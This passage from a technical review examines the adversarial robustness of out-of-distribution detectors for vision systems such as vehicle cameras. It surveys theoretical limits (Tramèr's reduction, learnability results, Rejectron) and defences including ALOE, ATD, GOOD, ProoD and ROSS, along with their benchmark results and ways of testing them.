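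An adversary can try to make several sensors fail at once. In one case, neither a camera nor a LiDAR detected a specially shaped object. Two cameras offer less protection than two different kinds of sensor, since both cameras can see the same adversarial patch. Using a different network for each camera may not help enough, since a perturbation that misleads one network can also mislead others.

Sensor failures are more plausibly independent when each sensor needs its own attack. Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR do not create radar echoes, so fooling the radar as well takes a second device or a second attacker. But the adversary can still launch both attacks at the same moment, so the difficulty of attacking both sensors at once measures the protection better than the product of their failure rates.

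The same multiplication is misleading for a classifier and its own monitor. For example, multiplying a 5% error rate by a 10% miss rate would give undetected errors on 0.5% of frames, but an attack can cause both failures at once. In Lorenz and colleagues' PGD test on ImageNet, the attack almost always fooled the classifier and the softmax detector flagged nothing, so nearly every attacked image produced an undetected error.

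### Average detection rates predict performance

Detection rates come from test sets in which attacks are usually common, but attacks may be rare on the road. Suppose 100 frames out of 100,000 are attacked, and the monitor detects 90% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 attacked frames and 4,995 clean ones, so only 1.8% of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

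Rare faults create the same difficulty, which statisticians address by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to do this even though the *p*-values depend on one another, and Bates and colleagues also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the rate despite this dependence. In a set of *m* frames, the procedure finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most *qk*/*m*, where *q* is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, and flags the *k* frames with the smallest *p*-values.

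Flagging 100 of 100,000 frames with *q* = 10% requires a *p*-value of 0.0001 or less for every flagged frame. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the engineer needs at least 9,999 calibration frames. The detector's score must also rank the attacked frames below nearly all clean ones, which few of the scores tested under attack could do.

An adversary can also choose which attacks to use. A 90% detection rate is an average over the attacks in a test, and an adversary who can try them beforehand will keep the ones that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 10 of the 100 attacked frames, about one in 9,500 of the 94,915 unflagged frames is attacked. If the adversary uses only attacks that the monitor misses, all 100 attacked frames go unflagged, and about one unflagged frame in 950 is attacked. That is slightly more than the one in 1,000 among all frames, so the absence of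 a flag is no longer evidence that a frame is clean.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

A sufficiently good detector would make these assumptions less important, but for small perturbations it would be hard to build. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version changed by up to ε. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that anyone who had such a detector could build a classifier that resists attacks at distance ε/2, which is itself a hard problem.

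Suppose an adversary has changed an image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the original image is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must be right.

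The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is useful for checking published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy against attacks of up to 8/255 would imply that a slow classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of the time, trained without extra data, was about 79% accurate at 4/255. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The results for one of them, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, implied at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the best available classifier had 59%.

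Many of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about the worst case. The comparison therefore shows that the results cannot hold against every attack, unless the papers contain an unrecognized breakthrough.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. Letting a system reject inputs can therefore double the perturbation it withstands. Methods with proven robustness fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255.

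None of this proves that robust detection is impossible. The comparison with existing classifiers would be weaker if more computation could make classifiers robust, although Tramèr cites evidence that the shortage is in data. The theorem does not cover patches if their size is measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed, because that measure does not obey the triangle inequality used in the proof. It also tells us little about coloured bands, because a budget large enough to allow them would include genuine photographs of other classes. Nor does it apply to a monitor that reads covered pixels or a second sensor, because that monitor has information missing from the altered image.

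### Learning to detect from normal data alone

Most OOD detectors are trained only on normal data but must recognise kinds of input absent from that data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible in principle. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They consider a collection of possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and call detection learnable if a single method approaches the best achievable detector for every pair as the training data grows.

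Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because some pairs overlap. An input in the overlap could be of either kind, and the training data has no unfamiliar examples from which to estimate how common they are there. Even when the distributions never overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^150,528 possible 224-by-224-pixel colour images, so the result offers little assurance about a detector trained on a few million photographs.

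Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection may not be learnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the type of detector is unrestricted. It becomes learnable if the two kinds of input are always more than some fixed distance apart, or if they do not overlap and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because benchmarks have convenient properties like these and because the test images are "average-case" samples. An adversary can choose worst cases and place inputs very close to familiar ones.

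These theorems do not cover every attacked sensor input. Fang and colleagues define unfamiliar inputs as members of new classes, which excludes a perturbed picture of a known truck. The theorems also show only that no single method works on all possible distributions, so a good detector for one known kind of jamming may still exist. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors.

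### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues let the adversary choose any test inputs, with full knowledge of the classifier. Their method, Rejectron, first trains a classifier *h* on labelled examples. After the adversary chooses the test inputs, Rejectron receives the whole batch without labels and looks for another classifier, *c*, that agrees with *h* on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. The training data cannot be used to tell which classifier is right where they disagree, so Rejectron rejects those inputs and then looks for another *c*.

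With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, the method limits, with high probability, the sum of two rates: the share of ordinary inputs it rejects and the share of test inputs it accepts and mislabels. The limit is roughly √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible combination. If *d* is 100 and *n* is a million, the limit is about 1%. For a large neural network, *d* can be in the millions, and the limit may then exceed 100%.

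According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which continues this line of work, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a guarantee of this kind requires a batch of unlabelled test examples. Someone reviewing a recorded drive would have that batch, but a car deciding whether to brake would not have time to collect one.

The input alone must also determine the correct label, by a rule that stays the same after training. Full saturation breaks this condition, because the same white frame could come from an empty road or one with a truck on it. A perfect LiDAR forgery breaks it too. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that meaningful learning against an adversary needs some relationship between the training and test labels.

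Rejectron may also reject most of what it receives. Its rejection rate on test inputs can exceed the rate on ordinary inputs by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With a 1% rejection rate on ordinary inputs and a distance of 0.6, it could reject up to 61% of test inputs. Rejecting inputs protects against wrong outputs, but an adversary who wants to stop a vehicle from using its camera could still succeed.

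Later work removes the need for a batch. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary can insert any number of them. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, by Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), improves the limits for this setting. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it can limit its mistakes to at most *d* log(1 + *T*)/log(4/3) on *T* inputs, while abstaining on no more than two clean inputs on average. For *d* = 10 and a million inputs, that is about 480 mistakes.

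Guarantees are much weaker when the clean distribution is unknown, even if the adversary must choose all the inserted inputs in advance. Mistakes can then grow in proportion to *T*ᵅ and abstentions on clean inputs in proportion to *dT*¹⁻ᵅ, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2 and the same *d* and *T*, this gives 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions on clean inputs, ignoring constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

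Their learner finds out the true label after every input or, in a harder version, after every prediction. A car's vision model receives no such correction. The labels must also be truthful, which again excludes a perfect forgery. Limiting the number of mistakes also does not limit the damage any one mistake can do.

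## Can a detector be made robust, and at what cost?

Researchers have built detectors that resist small perturbations much better than undefended scores do, but most of these detectors catch fewer unfamiliar images when there is no attack. Designers also usually intend them to accept an attacked image of a known object, even if the classifier mislabels it, so a robust OOD detector can still let wrong labels through.

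### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and then teaches the network to give the right answer for the attacked version. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, extended this to unfamiliar images with a method called ALOE. It trains on labelled familiar images *x* and a large collection of unrelated images *u*, and minimises

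E[max −log *p*true(*x* + δ)] + λ E[max −(1/*K*) Σ*ₖ* log *pₖ*(*u* + δ)].

Here E is an average over training images, *pₖ* is the softmax probability of class *k*, and each maximum is over changes δ within the budget. The *x* term grows when an attack lowers the probability of the correct class. The *u* term is smallest when all *K* classes have the same probability, so it grows when an attack makes the network confident about an unrelated image. The constant λ, which the team set to 0.5, balances the two terms.

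Suppose a three-class network gives an unrelated image the probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Its loss is 1.11, just above the minimum of 1.10. If PGD finds a change that turns the probabilities into 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss rises to 2.03, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. After many rounds, the network should resist the changes that PGD can find, but other changes may still fool it.

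Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with outlier exposure, which uses the same unrelated images without attacking them. The table gives results for both networks with ODIN as the score. The attack changed both familiar and unfamiliar test images, with a budget of 1/255.

| Familiar images | Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure | 99.92 | 97.18 | 14.14% |
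| Traffic signs | ALOE | 99.76 | 98.98 | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 98.55 | 34.29 | 99.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 98.55 | 92.69 | 41.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 90.14 | 20.02 | 99.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 85.75 | 66.61 | 88.50% |

The traffic-sign result is the most encouraging for vehicles, but the unfamiliar images in that test were textures, scenes and CIFAR-10 objects. An unknown road sign would be harder to separate from the known ones.

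Attacking the unrelated images during training made the detector much more robust. With the softmax score on CIFAR-10, adversarial training on familiar images alone gave an AUROC of 66.73 under attack. Adding unrelated images without attacking them raised it to 78.39, and attacking them too, as ALOE does, raised it to 91.26.

The protection weakened as the perturbation budget grew. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, ALOE with ODIN had an AUROC of 78.83 and missed 78.46% of the unfamiliar images. ALOE reduced clean classification accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.08% to 93.89%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 75.26% to 71.62%.

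Chen and colleagues also attacked only the classifier, again with a budget of 1/255. The ALOE detector flagged 8.85% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and 7.32% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images. Chen and colleagues count this low rate as correct behaviour, because a slightly altered picture of a truck still shows a truck. But under an attack with the same settings, the ALOE classifier mislabelled 15.98% of CIFAR-10 images and 44.03% of CIFAR-100 images. If the two tests used the same attacked images, at least 7% of the CIFAR-10 images and almost 37% of the CIFAR-100 images were mislabelled but not flagged, even if every flagged image was mislabelled.

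ALOE still made the whole system safer against this attack, mostly by making the classifier more robust. An ordinary classifier mislabelled about 75% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. ALOE's training prevented most of those errors, which left fewer for the detector to catch.

### Larger perturbations

A budget of 1/255 is small even for an invisible change. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) trained the earlier defences with a budget of 8/255 and attacked the detector's score using PGD at the same budget. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

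| Detector | No attack | False alarm | Hiding | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

OSAD adds layers that remove noise from the features. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy on clean inputs. OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the logits using a probability model for each class. ATD is the team's own method.

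The paper's claim that almost all earlier defences do worse than chance is based on the last column, where the attack changes both familiar and unfamiliar images and every earlier defence has an AUROC below 50. Several stay above 50 when the attack changes only one of the two kinds. Attacking both effectively doubles the attack budget, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that attacking only one is the more reasonable test in practice. Even so, the best earlier defence has a poor AUROC of 64.8 under a hiding attack.

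ALOE's clean AUROC was also much lower here than the 98.34 that Chen and colleagues reported for its softmax score. The test datasets differed, but another likely reason is that ALOE was trained here against changes eight times as large, which forces the network to ignore fine details that help separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) removes the last layer of a HAT classifier, leaving a network that turns images into features. A discriminator learns to distinguish the features of familiar images from all others. No collection of unfamiliar images covers everything, so a generator learns to produce artificial features that the discriminator classifies as familiar. During training, PGD perturbs the real images, including photographs of food that serve as outliers, but not the generated features, because the generator already optimizes those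 to be misclassified.

ATD needs its robust features. Replacing them with features from an ordinary classifier cut AUROC under hiding attacks from 86.2 to 14.7. ATD was tested with 100 attack steps, while the earlier defences were tested with ten, and its results changed by at most half a point under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-100, though, its AUROC was 73.9 under hiding attacks and 55.3 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked.

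Training a detector against one kind of attack can leave it highly vulnerable to the other. ATOM, another method from the ALOE team, was trained only against hiding attacks. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.3 on clean inputs to 15.6 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues used false-alarm attacks.

Like ALOE, ATD can recognise an attacked picture as showing a known object even when the classifier mislabels it. When PGD attacked only the classifier, the classifier mislabelled 37.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, yet the discriminator still ranked attacked CIFAR-10 images above unfamiliar ones in 91.8% of pairs (the AUROC). A high AUROC therefore does not show that the classifier's labels are safe to use.

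### Guaranteed limits on confidence

A detector that withstands PGD may still fail against a better attack. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) broke two published defences with attacks better suited to them. A certified detector avoids this uncertainty by computing a limit that no attack within the budget can exceed.

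*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, a training method that limits the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images. GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range it could take and carries these ranges through the network.

Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − *b* from pixel values *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.40, and each pixel can change by up to 0.01 in either direction. The unit's output is 0.60, but it can range from 2 × 0.49 − 0.41 = 0.57 to 2 × 0.51 − 0.39 = 0.63, and the method passes this range to the next layer. After the last layer, the method gives an upper limit on the difference between every pair of logits. If there are ten logits and none can exceed another by more than 0.97, no class can have a probability above 1/(1 + 9 exp(−0.97)), or 22.7%.

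GOOD guaranteed that same 22.7% limit on confidence for a picture of a chimpanzee, a class absent from CIFAR-10, under any change of up to 0.01 per pixel. A classifier completely uncertain among ten classes would give each one 10%. A detector with a softmax threshold of 50% would flag the chimpanzee under any attack within that limit on changes. The maximum change is about 2.6/255, a third of that in the 2022 re-test. For handwritten digits, which are much simpler images, the team used 0.3.

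The computed limits are often too wide. Suppose two units always output the same value, which lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the calculation treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.02 to 0.02. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks.

Enforcing the limit on every outlier also harms ordinary detection. Some outliers in the training collection show CIFAR-10 classes, and a network trained to have low confidence on them also has low confidence on many familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced the limit only on the easier outliers, such as the easiest 80% of each batch. Enforcing it on a larger share strengthens the guarantees but can worsen detection when there is no attack.

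In 2020 the three researchers reported that GOOD lost almost no accuracy. But a year later they put its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91%, called this far from the state of the art, and said that the method did not scale to ImageNet. For comparison, the ordinary ResNet-18 in Lorenz and colleagues' tests was 95.32% accurate.

Their later method, ProoD, separates the guarantee from the classifier. A small certified network estimates the probability *q* that an image is familiar, while an ordinary classifier of any design estimates the probability *cₖ* of each class on the assumption that it is. The final probability is

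*pₖ* = *q cₖ* + (1 − *q*)/*K*.

If *q* is low, the classes end up with nearly equal probabilities whatever the classifier outputs. Suppose there are ten classes and interval propagation proves that no change within the budget can raise *q* above 0.2. Even if an attack makes the classifier give one class a probability of 1, the final confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28. The method needs only one limit per image, instead of one for each pair of classes, because the small network makes only one decision.

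The guarantee weakens when the designer adjusts *q* to improve ordinary OOD detection. The small network tends to give low values to familiar images too, so ProoD adds a constant Δ to its output before converting it to a probability. With Δ = 2, a certified maximum of 0.2 becomes 0.65, and the limit on the final confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.68. Meinke and colleagues report that the full method loses almost no accuracy or ordinary OOD detection performance, but a guarantee of 0.68 may be too weak to be useful if many familiar images receive lower confidence.

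ProoD's guarantee excludes attacked images of known objects. If an attack makes the classifier label a truck "car" with confidence 0.99 while *q* stays at 0.95, the final confidence in "car" is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05/10, or about 0.95, and the detector accepts the image. Meinke and colleagues excluded these images because making a classifier robust on familiar images usually lowers its clean accuracy. That choice is reasonable for detecting new objects, but it leaves no guarantee against an adversary who wants a known truck mislabelled.

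Other designs try to cover both. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds a model that removes noise from the image and reports high certified accuracy on familiar images and better certified detection of unfamiliar ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that certified methods cannot yet compete with adversarial training against perturbations of 8/255, but give no figures for the comparison.

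### The median of noisy copies

Adversarial training requires a new network, which a company with an approved or expensive model may not want. Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS to protect the score of an existing classifier. ROSS makes 25 copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and scores them. It then computes the median score *m* and the median absolute deviation *d*, the median distance of the scores from *m*. They assume that noise changes the scores of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones.

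ROSS rewards stability only if the median is already high enough. It sets a cut-off *t* that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed. An image with a median below *t* simply receives the score *m*. Above *t*, the score is

*s* = *t* + (*m* − *t*)(1 + λ/*d*),

where λ sets the size of the bonus, usually 0.05.

Suppose *t* = 0.60 and five copies of a familiar image score 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. The median is 0.71 and the deviation is 0.01, so *s* = 0.60 + 0.11 × 6 = 1.26. Five copies of an unfamiliar image score 0.40, 0.55, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.95. The median is the same, but the deviation is 0.16, so *s* is 0.74.

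If the detector's threshold is *t*, the bonus cannot change a decision, because every image with a median above *t* passes with or without it. The bonus helps only at higher thresholds, or when a user ranks images by score. Using GEN, a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities, Stoica and colleagues report an FPR95 of 45.77% with the bonus and 53.79% with the median alone, so the test threshold was presumably above *t*.

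Under hiding attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ROSS raised the softmax score's AUROC from 3.76 to 52.65. The best variant reached 58.81 with fDBD, which estimates how far an image lies from the classifier's decision boundaries. These are large improvements on an almost completely inverted ranking, but they bring the detector only slightly above chance (50). On CIFAR-100, every variant stayed below 50 at this budget.

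ROSS resisted hiding attacks and false-alarm attacks about equally. PRO, which Wenxi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, perturbs each image to lower its score, on the premise that the scores of familiar images fall less. It is less balanced than ROSS. With fDBD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its AUROC was 54.11 under false-alarm attacks but only 19.62 under hiding attacks. PRO did slightly better than ROSS against false-alarm attacks at 2/255, so the better choice depends on which attack the defender expects.

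The amount of noise determines how much clean performance ROSS gives up. The table gives AUROC for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | No attack | Hiding, 4/255 | Hiding, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 55.65 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 66.65 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 71.62 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.21 | 50.46 |

Raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowers the score on clean images by about six points and raises it under the strongest attack by 35. Raising the noise further to 0.25 worsens the results in every column. At that level, the attack changes the results little because the noise has already removed most of what distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A small drop under attack is therefore evidence of robustness only if the clean result is good.

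ROSS adds little delay on a graphics card, which can process the 25 copies of each image together. In the team's test, the time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.43 milliseconds. The delay might be longer on a vehicle whose processor is already busy.

The attacks in the main tests optimised the base score of a single image, although ROSS uses the median score over noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at ROSS, using expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many random versions of the input. ROSS's AUROC was about three points higher under this attack than under ordinary PGD. They conclude that PGD is usually the stronger test at this noise level, because averaging over random copies gives the attack a less precise direction.

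This is reasonable evidence against a simple failure, but it covers only CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies instead of 25. An attacker who knows the detector can always use PGD instead, so an adaptive attack that does worse than PGD has not found the worst case. Trying both attacks on every image and keeping the more damaging result would be a stricter test. The team also tested ROSS on ImageNet, but only without attacks.

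### Testing a claim of robustness

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. Level 1 uses strong attacks with settings that do not weaken them, so single-step FGSM alone is not enough. Level 2 adds other models and more realistic data, preferably ImageNet, because a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is too easy. At level 3, the designer develops countermeasures and considers how an attacker might bypass them, for example by replacing a step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation. Level 4 uses attacks adapted to the detector, including ones that make unfamiliar images look familiar.

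They recommend at least level 1 for every new OOD detector and do not see level 4 as the ultimate goal for the field. That makes sense for a detector meant to notice new kinds of objects, but level 4 is the relevant level for one sold as protection against an adversary, because the adversary can adapt.

OSAD's results show how much the choice of attack target matters. In the re-test, its AUROC was 81.3 under an attack on the classifier, the target its designers had used, but fell to 54.4 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector with the same budget. The evidence for ATD is stronger by the standards of Lorenz and colleagues, because the attacks targeted ATD's own output, but the tests used small images. The largest familiar dataset was TinyImageNet, where ATD's AUROC under hiding attacks was 78.1 at a budget of only 4/255.

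Miss rates at a fixed threshold are less encouraging than AUROC. Under hiding attacks on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, ROSS with fDBD had a respectable AUROC of 74.58 but missed 60.51% of the unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of the clean images. At 8/255 it missed 81.99%. A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous video, so a practical threshold would have to be more lenient and would miss even more unfamiliar images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured ATD's detection only by AUROC, so its miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is unknown.

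A fairer safety test would set the detector's threshold on clean inputs at an alarm rate the operator can tolerate, run the most damaging attack available, and measure the share of all attacked inputs that produce wrong outputs the detector misses. By this measure, a system with a worse detector can be safer if its classifier is more robust. Suppose an attack makes an ordinary classifier misclassify 990 of 1,000 images and the detector catches 90% of these errors, so 99 get through. If the same attack makes a more robust classifier misclassify only 160 images and its detector catches half of them, 80 get through.
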